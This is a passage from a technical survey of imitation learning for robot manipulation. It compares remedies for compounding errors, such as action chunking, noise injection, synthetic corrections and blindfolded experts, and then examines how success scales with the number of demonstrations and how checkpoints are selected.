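|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
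| Fitting a block | 200 | 199 | 14.7 | 43.3 | 16.3 | 70.7 |
| Fitting a block that lies on its side | 200 | 303 | 0 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 51.3 |
| Threading | 200 | 200 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Placing a lampshade (real robot) | 225 | 276 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Putting a square nut on a peg | 20 | 80 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 56.0 |
| Putting a mug in a drawer | 20 | 85 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
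| Fitting a block that lies on its side | 10 | 100 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| Inserting a table leg (real robot) | 50 | 150 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 50.0 |

The gains were largest with about 200 expert runs, when the expert data were plentiful but narrow. With 10 or 20 expert runs, offline reinforcement learning without widening already beat BC in all three tasks, and widening clearly helped only with the square nut. In threading, widening more than doubled offline reinforcement learning's success rate, but RISE was still only about five points ahead of BC. Smoothing can blur the difference between nearby actions, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to judge where a task can be done less precisely.

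Play data are easy to collect, and the same recordings can serve several tasks. One set helped with both putting the nut on a peg and hanging it on a hook. But in some cases the expert and non-expert recordings still didn't overlap after the widening. If nobody moved the block from the far corner towards the middle, the value function cannot propagate reward back to that corner, and stronger smoothing would only apply actions from states where the right move is different.

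The robot can collect the missing recordings itself. Huang and colleagues ran a weak policy, added its successes to the expert data and its failures to the remaining data, and trained again. After two rounds, the success rate with the lampshade rose from 20% to 60%. This is no longer strictly offline learning, since the robot has to act and someone has to judge each attempt, but it records the states the policy reaches.

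## Changing how demonstrations are recorded and how actions are executed

Running a weak policy to record missing states takes a lot of resources. Several other remedies leave the BC loss almost unchanged and instead change how the expert records demonstrations, what software adds to the recordings afterwards, or how the policy executes its actions. These changes supply corrections near the expert's path or reduce the need for them. The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues do not apply to most of these remedies, because the bounds assume ordinary expert recordings and, for stable systems, a smooth policy that responds only to the current state.

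| Remedy | What changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Action chunking | The policy executes several actions before it looks at the state again | Dynamics in which disturbances die out by themselves |
| Noise injection | Random disturbances act on the system while the expert records | An expert who can record new runs and recover from the disturbances |
| Blindfolding | The expert sees less than the learner does | An expert who can record new runs, and a policy with memory |
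| Calibrated noise | Software adds disturbed states and return paths to finished recordings | A simulator, and a controller that connects nearby states |
| Synthetic corrections | Software computes actions that lead back to recorded states | A model of the dynamics that is accurate near the recordings |
| Taylor-series imitation | The policy also matches how the expert's actions change with the state | The expert's derivatives, or its actions in nearby states |

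### Why looking less often can help

In action chunking, a policy predicts $\ell$ actions from one state and executes them without observing the states in between. Zhang and colleagues explain its benefits through stability. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the system $x'=0.9x+u$ is stable when $u=0$, but the learner applies $u=0.2x$, so every deviation grows by 10% per step. Each wrong action enlarges the deviation, which makes the next wrong action larger.

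Suppose the learner plans with a wrong model, in which each state is half the one before. From state $x$ it plans the actions $0.2x$, $0.1x$, $0.05x$ and so on. If it executes a chunk of $\ell$ actions without observing the state in between, the real state at the end is $(1.5\times0.9^\ell-0.5\times0.5^\ell)\,x$.

| Actions per chunk | Change in a deviation over one chunk | A deviation of 0.01 after 48 steps |
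|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | 0.97 |
| 2 | × 1.09 | 0.079 |
| 4 | × 0.95 | 0.0056 |
| 8 | × 0.64 | 0.0007 |
| 16 | × 0.28 | 0.0002 |

The policy and its model have the same errors in every row. With long chunks, the planned pushes shrink and the system's own stability removes most of the deviation before the policy next reacts to it. Taking no action would leave an even smaller deviation, 0.00006, but would not perform the task.

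Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the trajectory error, which adds up the squared differences between the learner's and the expert's states and actions, counting at most 1 per step. The real system must be open-loop stable, with constants $c$ and $\lambda$ as defined earlier, and policies must have slopes of at most $L$. The learned policy must also be stable in some model of the dynamics, though the model can be wrong. If the chunk length satisfies

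$$\ell>\frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L,c)\big)}{\log(1/\lambda)},$$

where $\mathrm{poly}$ is a polynomial the theorem leaves unspecified, the trajectory error is at most a constant times the squared action error on the expert's recordings. The constant does not depend on the horizon. With $\lambda=0.9$, doubling the value of the polynomial adds only about seven steps to the required length.

The policy has to execute the chunk for chunking to slow the growth of deviations. If it predicts 16 actions but executes only the first before predicting again, deviations in the example still grow by a factor of 1.1 per step.

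### The price of acting without looking

Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated task in which a robot hangs a tool on a frame. The 50 or 100 demonstrations came from a trained policy that had access to the full state and always chose the same action in the same state. The results therefore could not be due to hidden information or inconsistent demonstrators, two common explanations for why chunking works. Executing longer chunks greatly improved success up to a point, while predicting further ahead made less difference.

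Success fell beyond that point. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 lasts 1.6 seconds, and the policy cannot respond if the tool slips in that time. The lane-keeping car makes ten decisions per second, so a chunk of 16 would also last 1.6 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car would travel 32 metres before the policy acted on a new observation of the road.

Chunking failed badly in HalfCheetah, where the policy controls the joints directly and no low-level controller brings the robot back to a planned position. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to open-loop instability. Robot arms that track target positions are better candidates for chunking. However, Goyal found few clearly stable states in such tasks, so the theorem's condition may not fully explain why chunking works there. The experiments also didn't enforce the condition that the policy be stable in some model.

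### Recording the expert under noise

If the system is not open-loop stable, changing the policy's form is not enough in the worst case, and the recordings themselves have to change. In the version of noise injection that Zhang and colleagues study, the expert looks at the state $x_t$ and chooses an action $\pi^E(x_t)$, but the system receives

$$\pi^E(x_t)+\sigma z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a random direction and $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance. The recording stores the intended action $\pi^E(x_t)$. If the noise turns the lane-keeping car slightly left, the next recorded pair contains a car to the left of its usual path and an expert steering right.

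Adding noise during recording helps distinguish the two systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, which produce identical recordings without it. If noise pushes the first coordinate to 0.1 while the second is zero, the expert applies $-0.125$ to the first coordinate in the first system and about $+0.094$ in the second. The learner can therefore identify the correction it needs from a single disturbed step.

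The noise doesn't have to disturb every direction equally. For small deviations $\delta_t$ from the expert's path, the dynamics are approximately

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(A_t+B_tK_t)\,\delta_t+B_t\,e_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the next state responds to the state and the action, $K_t$ is the slope of the expert's policy, and $e_t$ is an error in the action. The same equation applies whether $e_t$ is injected noise or the learner's own error. Directions in which action errors grow most therefore also receive the most varied data, and the learner can largely ignore directions that the noise barely reaches.

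For smooth dynamics and policies, and an expert that keeps the system stable, Zhang and colleagues prove that the trajectory error is at most of order

$$\frac{H}{\sigma^2}\times(\text{squared action error on a half-clean, half-disturbed dataset}).$$

This holds for noise up to a limit set by the smoothness of the dynamics and the policy. The growth with the horizon is linear instead of exponential, and under a further mild condition it disappears once the action error is small enough. The theorem assumes smoothness, so it may not apply to a robot hand that makes and breaks contact with objects.

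### Clean actions and clean runs

When noise is added to the expert's actions, performance depends on whether the recording stores the intended action or the noisy action the system received. In HalfCheetah, noise with $\sigma=1$ changes each of the six action components by about 0.4, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. At this level, training on the received actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended actions improved performance.

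A dataset should also contain some runs without noise. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the system $x'=x+u$ and an expert that applies $u=-x$. The expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. If the noise added at each step always has length $\sigma$, every later state in a noisy run is exactly $\sigma$ away from zero. A policy that chooses wrong actions only within $\sigma/2$ of zero would fit the noisy runs perfectly but fail at zero, where the noise-free expert spends nearly all its time. Adding one noise-free run would reveal the error because it includes states at zero.

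In HalfCheetah, the exact mixture made little difference once there were enough disturbed runs. Noise also improved results in the tool-hanging task, but it can conflict with long chunks because a policy cannot predict from the first state of a chunk how the expert will respond to disturbances that have not happened yet.

### Matching the noise to the learner's errors

An older method adapts the noise to the policy. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, argue that the expert should experience disturbances similar to the learner's mistakes. Their algorithm, whose name stands for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories, repeats four steps:

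1. The expert records demonstrations under the current noise.
2. The learner trains a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. The algorithm measures the differences between the policy's actions and the expert's, and computes their covariance $\hat\Sigma$, which describes how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together.
4. It scales the covariance to the error it expects from the final policy and uses the result as the new noise.

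The scaled noise has covariance

$$\Sigma=\frac{\alpha}{H\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma,$$

where $\alpha$ is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the variances. Suppose the policy's typical error is 0.2 for steering and 0.05 for the accelerator. If the final error over a run is likely to be three times the present squared error, the new noise has typical sizes of about 0.35 and 0.09. The expert then gets more practice at correcting steering than speed.

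Laskey and colleagues support the method with a bound on the difference between the policy's total error on the disturbed expert's runs and its total error on its own runs. The bound is $H\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence between the two distributions of runs. Since the error is at most 1 per step, the bound is informative only if KL over a whole run is below 2, and they don't prove that the noise brings it that low.

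DART matched DAgger in four MuJoCo tasks with only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration, while plain BC did worse in Walker and Humanoid. In Humanoid, the disturbances reduced the expert's reward by 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. In a test on a physical robot, four people demonstrated how to push objects aside to reach a bottle, and each policy was trained on 40 demonstrations. Policies trained with DART succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 49% for BC. When the assumed error $\alpha$ was doubled, the success rate fell to 72%, perhaps because the stronger noise made the robot harder to control, though the seven-point difference could also be due to chance.

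Zhang and colleagues later compared fixed-size noise with DAgger and DART, each of which collected the same total number of runs in five rounds. In HalfCheetah, fixed-size noise did about as well as the two adaptive methods when it was strong enough. In Humanoid, it was more reliable than either. The researchers suggest that DAgger was less reliable because its early policies performed badly, and DART because it concentrated the noise in too few directions.

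Laskey and colleagues found that noise of equal size in every direction led to unsafe policies, which seems to contradict this result, but they used much more noise. In Humanoid, which has 17 action components, their noise had a variance of 1 in each component, so a typical disturbance had length 4.1. Zhang's team tested lengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, and kept half of the runs free of noise. The two experiments are consistent if the size of the noise matters more than its shape, but finding a good size can take several rounds of recording and testing.

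### Estimating the noise after recording

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) estimates the noise from a diffusion policy's errors, so the expert never has to control a disturbed robot. It compares the policy's predicted actions with the expert's along recorded runs to find the shape of the noise.

The algorithm estimates the size of the policy's error by running the policy in a simulator while guiding it towards the expert's path. It adds random noise to the expert's planned actions, then uses the diffusion policy to remove that noise. More noise gives the policy more influence over the resulting actions. The algorithm measures how far from the expert's path the robot settles at 13 noise levels, then extrapolates to the unguided policy. Running the policy alone would be less informative, because it may take a different valid route around an obstacle, and its distance from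 the expert's path would then not measure an error.

The algorithm then uses this noise to sample states around the recorded path, and a simple controller creates smooth movements from those states back to the path. The policy trains on these movements as well as the original data. In a planar reaching task, the comparison used HG-DAgger, a form of DAgger in which the expert decides when to take over. BC alone succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. The fixed noise levels in the table are multiples of the robot's typical movement per step.

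| Method | Success after round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 79.9% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| With fixed noise of size 4 | 82.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| With fixed noise of size 16 | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| With calibrated noise | 82.0% | 86.5% | 89.3% |

Calibration matched the best fixed noise level without a search but did not beat it, although the best level fell as the policy improved. In a more realistic simulation of reaching for an engine lever, calibrated noise raised the success rate from 57.4% to 68.8% after one round, but the advantage fell to about five percentage points after two.

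The calibration happens after recording, but the full method isn't strictly offline, because a planning program with access to the simulator supplied further corrections in each round. The method also started from 500 demonstrations. With only a few, the policy could memorise them and make only tiny errors on the expert's path, which would make the estimated noise too small.

### Computing corrections from a local model

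Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, create corrections from the expert's recordings alone. They train a model to predict the change in state, $\hat f(s,a)$, with a penalty when its predictions change too sharply between nearby states. The model then produces synthetic state-action pairs in two ways. BackTrack looks for a state from which a recorded action would lead to a recorded state. DisturbedAction changes a recorded action slightly and looks for a state from which the changed action would lead to the recorded next state:

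$$s+\hat f(s,\,a+\Delta)=s'.$$

In the system $x'=0.9x+u$, let the recording contain only the state 0 and the action 0. If the action is changed to $-0.04$, the correct model gives a starting state of $0.04/0.9$, or about 0.044. The new pair in the dataset has this state and the action $-0.04$, which returns the system to the recorded state in one step. The expert in the earlier example would have returned more gradually, so synthetic actions need not match the expert's corrections.

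The method discards states too far from the recordings, because the model's error grows with distance. For BackTrack, the error is at most

$$\epsilon+(K_1+K_2)\,d,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error at the recorded pair, $d$ is the distance from the recorded state, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how quickly the real and learned dynamics change. The correction a policy needs also grows in proportion to $d$, so a small $d$ does not guarantee that the correction points the right way.

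Suppose that, for the two systems with identical recordings, the model correctly captures the effect of actions but assumes that the first coordinate doesn't change apart from that effect. Its correction subtracts the whole deviation, so $a=-1$. At each step, this shrinks deviations to a quarter of their size in the first system, but nearly doubles them and reverses their sign in the second. CCIL remains subject to the lower bound because it uses only ordinary expert recordings to train a smooth policy. It helps when the assumption of smooth dynamics happens to extend the model in the right direction.

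Ke and colleagues report that CCIL performed best in 10 of 14 simulated tasks. The next table gives average rewards in five of these tasks, with small disturbances to sensors and actions during testing. "State noise" means BC trained on slightly altered states with the recorded actions unchanged.

| Task | Demonstrations | BC | BC with state noise | CCIL | Expert without disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
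| Hopper | 25 | 1,984 | 1,564 | 2,631 | 3,234 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1,923 | 2,893 | 3,538 | 4,592 |
| Ant | 10 | 2,965 | 3,777 | 3,338 | 3,880 |
| HalfCheetah | 50 | 8,309 | 8,469 | 8,757 | 12,135 |
| Pushing a coffee cup | 50 | 1,288 | 2,551 | 2,484 | 4,488 |

CCIL outperformed plain BC in all five tasks, but simple state noise outperformed CCIL in Ant and roughly matched it on the coffee cup task. State noise mainly teaches the policy not to react to small changes, so smoother behaviour may also explain part of CCIL's benefit. The differences in Hopper and Walker2d have large uncertainties. Sudden contacts limit the method, and Ke and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

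### Matching the expert's slope

Noise and synthetic corrections provide data about how actions should change near the expert's path. Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, add this information directly to the loss. If the learner has drifted a distance $\Gamma$ from the expert, its action error is at most

$$\text{error on the expert's path}+(\text{difference in slopes})\times\Gamma+O(\Gamma^2).$$

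In the one-dimensional example, the learner and the expert both choose zero at $x=0$, so BC finds no error there, but their slopes differ by 0.6. Taylor-series imitation learning penalises differences in the derivatives as well as in the actions:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{p}\max_t\,\big\lVert\partial_x^j\big(\pi(x_t)-\pi^E(x_t)\big)\big\rVert,$$

where $x_t$ are the expert's states. BC corresponds to $p=0$, and $p=1$ also matches the slopes.

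The order of derivatives the learner needs to match depends on how much the expert's system drifts in response to action errors. If the drift shrinks faster than in proportion to the action error, accurate BC is enough. In a system such as $x'=0.9x+u$, the drift is proportional to the error, so matching the slope matters. Pfrommer and colleagues found that the additional loss greatly improved performance on MuJoCo tasks where BC failed, and that it also helped DAgger and DART.

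Ordinary recordings contain the expert's actions but not the derivatives of those actions with respect to the state. Software can compute these derivatives if the expert is a neural network or a control program. Otherwise, the learner needs the expert's actions in slightly shifted states, and a human driver cannot say exactly how much the steering would change if the car were one centimetre to the left. Noise injection obtains similar information by displacing the car slightly and recording what the driver does next.

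*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) extends the method to uncertain dynamics. It trains the policy to match the expert under the worst distribution of states within a set distance of the recorded path, and adds a term for avoiding unsafe regions. Since the expert's actions off the path are unknown, it approximates them with the derivatives on the path, which it assumes are available. The extension therefore needs the same extra information as the original method.

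### Hiding information from the expert

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tested whether demonstrations from an expert who sees less help a policy with new variations of a task. They hid part of the camera image from the expert but stored the full image for the learner. An expert who can't see the shape of a hole has to feel around with the peg instead of rotating it until the shapes match, and that search may also work for other shapes. The policy needs memory, because a useful search depends on what the robot has already tried.

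Their theorem covers $m$ training tasks with $n$ recordings each and a finite list of actions $\mathcal A$. The part of the bound that concerns new tasks is of order

$$RH\sqrt{\frac{I\,|\mathcal A|}{m}},$$

where $R$ limits the total reward and $I$ measures how much the expert's decisions depend on information about the particular task. Reducing $I$ to a quarter lowers this term as much as recording four times as many tasks. The full bound also charges for any mistakes that the blindfold causes.

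In one experiment, people inserted square and star-shaped pegs while blindfolded by either random noise in the image or a mask over the hole. They made 400 recordings with each type of blindfold. The test added two new shapes.

| What the expert saw | Experts' success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
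| Strongest noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The improvement on the square and star can't come from generalising to new shapes. Experts who couldn't see the hole probably made more misaligned attempts and corrected them, so their recordings covered more of the states a learned policy reaches. In that respect, blindfolding the expert is like injecting noise, except that the deviations come from the expert's own uncertainty.

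Recording more steps alone did not have the same effect as blindfolding the expert. In a maze game, Zisselman and colleagues trained one policy on 2,000 blindfolded demonstrations and another on 4,600 ordinary ones, to match the total number of steps. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations still overfitted to the training mazes. But the blindfold has to suit the task, because an expert who sees too little may wander almost at random.

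## How performance changes with the number of demonstrations

Recording more demonstrations is a simpler alternative to every other remedy for scarce data. Learning curves show how much it helps, but their shape also depends on which demonstrations the learner gets, how long it trains and how researchers pick the final policy.

### From 12 to 200 recordings of one task

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four kinds of policy to make a low-cost robot arm pick up a green ball lying among two red ones and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds. Two of them, ACT (a transformer that predicts 100 actions at a time) and a diffusion policy, learned from scratch except for an image encoder pretrained on photographs. The other two, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, are vision-language-action models pretrained on many other robot recordings. The table shows success rates in percent, with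 95% intervals in brackets.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, from scratch | 3 (0–13) | 28 (16–43) | 45 (31–60) | 93 (80–97) | 88 (74–95) |
| Diffusion policy, from scratch | 0 (0–16) | 30 (15–52) | 50 (37–63) | 20 (10–37) | 40 (25–58) |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 5 (1–17) | 10 (4–23) | 53 (37–67) | 35 (22–50) | 38 (24–53) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned | 40 (26–55) | 70 (55–82) | 68 (52–80) | 75 (60–86) | 73 (57–84) |

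Each entry for ACT and SmolVLA combines four training seeds with ten test runs each. The entries for $\pi_{0.5}$ come from three models and 40 runs, and those for the diffusion policy come from two seeds and 20 to 50 runs. Even when Cowling tested the same policy twice on the same ten ball positions, the scores differed by an average of two successes out of ten.

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed the gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most runs but often lost it, and with 100 or more it rarely failed.

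The dips in two of the curves don't show that more data does harm. In 94 of SmolVLA's 200 runs, the arm never left its starting position. When it did move, it succeeded in 66%, 61% and 71% of runs with 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. The operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving in the demonstrations, so a policy could learn to stay still at the start. The diffusion policy stayed still in 106 of 110 runs before Cowling cut the pause from its training data. The version shown here was trained after that cut. It still dips at 100 demonstrations, mostly because one seed failed all 20 of its tests.

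The flat ends of the curves are also hard to interpret because each policy trained for the same number of steps regardless of dataset size. ACT made about 130 passes through the 12 demonstrations but only about eight through the 200. $\pi_{0.5}$ made about 31 and two passes, respectively, so it may have stopped improving because it trained too little on the larger datasets.

All models trained on 12 demonstrations used the same 12, so the intervals don't include variation from the choice of demonstrations, which may matter. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), Cowling found that the two test positions with the lowest success were 60 and 38 millimetres from the nearest green ball position in those 12 recordings, while the position with the highest success was 9 millimetres away. Ten positions are too few to establish a link, but we would expect this pattern if the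 errors come from states missing from the demonstrations.

### Splitting a task in two

In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot needs fewer demonstrations if it doesn't learn the whole movement at once. They divided each task into alignment, where the gripper moves into the right position relative to an object, and interaction, where it manipulates the object. For each part, they used either BC or retrieval.

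The retrieval method looks up the stored demonstration whose object is most similar in shape and position. If the object has moved ten centimetres and turned by 30 degrees since that demonstration, the robot shifts and turns its starting pose in the same way. It then replays the recorded movement without further visual feedback.

The main experiment covered 12 tasks with familiar objects and eight with new ones, and varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 50 per task. Retrieval for both parts (MT3) did better with three demonstrations per task than every other method did with 50. BC for both parts also generally outperformed a single BC policy with the same kind of network, so the split itself helped. Each point on the curves for familiar objects averages 36 attempts, so a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points.

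The advantage shrank as data increased. Between 10 and 50 demonstrations per task, the split methods levelled off while the single policy improved faster. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single policy to overtake them eventually, though it didn't in their tests. The split acts like a strong constraint, supplying structure that the policy can't learn from a small dataset but also preventing it from learning anything that doesn't fit that structure.

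A second experiment divided 150 demonstrations among 10, 30 or 50 tasks. The single policy improved as the number of tasks grew, even though the number of demonstrations per task fell from 15 to three. It performed about as well with 150 demonstrations across 50 tasks as with 600 across 12 tasks.

MT3 learned 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each, and recording all the demonstrations took 17 hours. It succeeded in 78% of attempts with familiar objects and 68% with new ones. It often failed when the robot had to react during the movement, for example when folding cloth.

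"One demonstration" has an unusual meaning here because both methods use additional data. MT3 relies on a shape encoder trained on other data, and for the BC policies, software generated 1,000 simulated approach movements from each demonstration.

### More recordings of the same kind

*EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion policies on 50, 200, 500 and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of four tasks, generated by scripted programs. Success rates hardly changed above 200 demonstrations, but the policies still failed often. With 1,000 demonstrations, they succeeded in 70% of attempts at lifting a banana, 78% at opening a drawer, 51% at pushing a pear and 0.5% at putting an object in a closed drawer. Each figure comes from 1,024 test runs, so test noise can't explain the failures.

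Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised the average over the four tasks from about 50% to about 90%. With only 50 demonstrations, the reported average was 58.2%. This figure is presumably for policies after reinforcement learning, since policies without it scored lower even with 1,000 demonstrations.

Demonstrations from a script that always does the same thing add little after the first few hundred. Xu and colleagues used software to expand six human demonstrations of a robot stacking a banana on a can into 1,000 varied ones. A policy trained on these did substantially better than one trained on 1,000 scripted demonstrations.

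The demonstrator's skill also affects performance. For the robomimic study, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 300 demonstrations from six people. The table shows success rates in percent for putting a square nut on a rod, averaged over three seeds.

| Training data | Plain BC | BC with a recurrent network |
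|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations from the two least skilled people | 22.0 ± 4.3 | 39.3 ± 3.8 |
| 100 demonstrations from the two most skilled people | 58.7 ± 2.5 | 66.0 ± 2.8 |
| All 300 demonstrations | 52.7 ± 6.6 | 78.0 ± 4.3 |

Plain behavioural cloning gained nothing from the 200 demonstrations by less skilled people, while a network with memory improved by 12 points. The same study tested training on half and a fifth of each dataset. Simple tasks, such as lifting a cube, needed only a fraction of the data, but harder ones might have benefited from more than the full set.

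### Fine-tuning a pretrained policy

In Cowling's experiment, pretraining gave $\pi_{0.5}$ a lead over ACT of about 40 points with 12 or 25 demonstrations. With 100 or 200, ACT scored higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

*How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compared six pretrained models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks grouped into suites of ten. Demonstration counts in the table are per suite, so 50 means about five per task. The "Spatial" suite varies the layout of objects, and the "Long" suite has tasks with several stages. Success rates are in percent.

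| Model | Spatial, 10 | Spatial, 25 | Spatial, 50 | Spatial, all 432 | Long, 50 | Long, 100 | Long, all 379 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 9.2 | 35.8 | 63.0 | 97.7 | 14.5 | 49.8 | 85.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 49.0 | 75.0 | 94.2 | 97.2 | 66.5 | 86.8 | 98.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 12.5 | 44.8 | 73.0 | 98.8 | 24.5 | 50.0 | 89.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 30.8 | 97.2 | 28.0 | 56.0 | 88.4 |

With all the Spatial data, the four models have almost equal scores, but with 50 demonstrations the scores range from 31% to 94%. The two versions of GR00T show that a newer model isn't necessarily better with few demonstrations. Each score comes from a single training run, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

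The two $\pi$ models share an architecture, so Chand and Villa Floran attribute the difference between them mainly to pretraining. The data for $\pi_{0.5}$ combined recordings from varied robots with web data and examples of dividing a task into subtasks. SmolVLA was trained on datasets that hobbyists and researchers shared through the LeRobot software project. None of these comparisons measures how closely the pretraining data resemble the test tasks. This matters because a policy that needs 25 demonstrations after seeing thousands of similar grasps has solved a different problem from one with no pretraining.

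Performance with few demonstrations also depends on the size of the pretrained model. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports that, with five demonstrations per task on LIBERO's "Goal" suite, the success rate rose from 39.4% with a 2-billion-parameter backbone to 77.4% with a 552-billion-parameter one. The gap generally narrowed as the number of demonstrations increased.

Limiting which weights can change to prevent overfitting can do more harm than good. When Chand and Villa Floran froze the vision and language part of $\pi_{0.5}$, its success on the Spatial suite with 25 demonstrations fell from 75% to 29%. In tests with all the data, freezing hardly affected the newer GR00T models, whose vision and language parts had also been largely frozen in pretraining. Cowling also froze this part of $\pi_{0.5}$, which may be another reason its performance levelled off.

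Cowling also tried low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights, here 0.07% of the model. It succeeded in 4 of 110 runs, compared with 130 of 200 for the version in the table. Raising the learning rate tenfold took one of the failed models from 0 to 5 successes in 10 runs, so the low-rank version had probably underfitted. Averaging the weights, which had reduced the swings in Walker2d, made little difference to $\pi_{0.5}$ (33 successes in 50 with averaging and 34 without), probably because the training schedule had already lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak.

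The demonstrations must suit the pretrained policy as well as the task. *DATAFARM* (2026) tested this with a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at three new tasks. Fine-tuning on successful runs by a motion planner raised the success rate to 8.3%, while planner demonstrations aligned with the policy's own data distribution raised it to 56.7%. In one test, 20 aligned demonstrations raised success from 0% to 65%.

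### Starting states and memorised paths

Scores from different papers often can't be plotted on one curve of performance against number of demonstrations, even when the task has the same name. Papers differ in how they subsample the demonstrations, what supplementary data they use, and how far their tests take the policy from the demonstrated states.

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* that a policy can score well on some standard tests by copying recorded actions, so a high score on these tests doesn't show that it has learned the task. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, they recorded one run with a score of −106.5 and blindly replayed its actions in 100 new runs. The average score was −104.9, and anything above −110 counts as a solution. In Hopper, they looked up the most similar recorded state at each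 step and copied its action. This earned 3,530 points, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

Their alternative, Labyrinth, generates small mazes and guarantees that no maze appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The policy receives an image of the whole maze and moves one tile at a time. Software can compute the best action in every position, so researchers can check individual decisions as well as the final result. The table shows how many of 100 mazes in each set the policies solved. IUPE, like GAIL, learns partly by acting in the training mazes.

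| Method | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37 | 6 | 2 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 |
| BC, trained ten times longer | 100 | 41 | 34 |
| BC, larger image network | 100 | 56 | 53 |

The first four rows are a weaker measure of generalisation than they seem, because BC couldn't solve most of the mazes in its training set. Longer training raised its test score from 2 to 34. The last row is a better measure because the policy solved every training maze. It solved only about half of the new ones, and some of those solutions may be memorised paths, since the start and goal stayed in opposite corners and small mazes with different walls can share a route.

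### The best of many checkpoints

Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy regularly during training and reported its highest success rate. Each policy that did not use camera images had 40 tests of 50 runs each. If such a policy's true success rate were 50% throughout training, each test result would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. The highest of 40 independent results would then be about 65% on average, 15 points above the true rate.

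Larger tests reduce this bias. Chand and Villa Floran also reported the best checkpoint, but they used 400 runs per test and about 12 tests per training run. By the same calculation, the excess is about 4 points. Cowling tested only the final checkpoint of each run, which avoids the bias but may understate the performance of policies that peak early.

An offline learner couldn't have found the best checkpoint, because finding it took 2,000 runs in the environment. The same applies to a penalty strength or chunk length that researchers chose by comparing test scores. A method with more settings to adjust has more chances to benefit from this kind of selection.

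### Choosing settings without test runs

Checkpoints can also be chosen without test runs, by their prediction error on held-out demonstrations (the validation loss). According to Cowling's summary, choosing checkpoints this way in the experiments of Mandlekar and colleagues could sacrifice between half and all of the success rate that their best checkpoint achieved. Selection bias explains only part of this gap, since in the example above it would make an equally good policy look 23% worse.

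Cowling's follow-up compared action error on 25 held-out demonstrations with success in 930 runs on the real robot. For each type of policy, models with lower error succeeded more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would succeed more often, though about ten runs per model could reveal only large differences.

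This error was misleading when used to compare different types of policy. The diffusion policy trained on the uncut recordings had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. Its error was low partly because it covered only 24 steps ahead, compared with 100 for ACT. The error also can't show that an arm will never start, because the human always moved in the held-out demonstrations. Among the SmolVLA runs in which the arm did start, the error predicted success well.

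Early stopping also depends on which error is measured. A diffusion policy's training loss measures how well it removes noise from a recorded action, not how good its final action is. On held-out data, this loss rose as much as fivefold during training, while the error of the final actions fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every diffusion and SmolVLA run at the first saved checkpoint.

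Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, propose a measure that takes account of when an error happens. It first estimates a tolerance $\eta_t$ for each held-out state from how much the recorded actions differ in similar states. If the policy's action is a distance $\delta_t$ from the recorded one, the step gets the score

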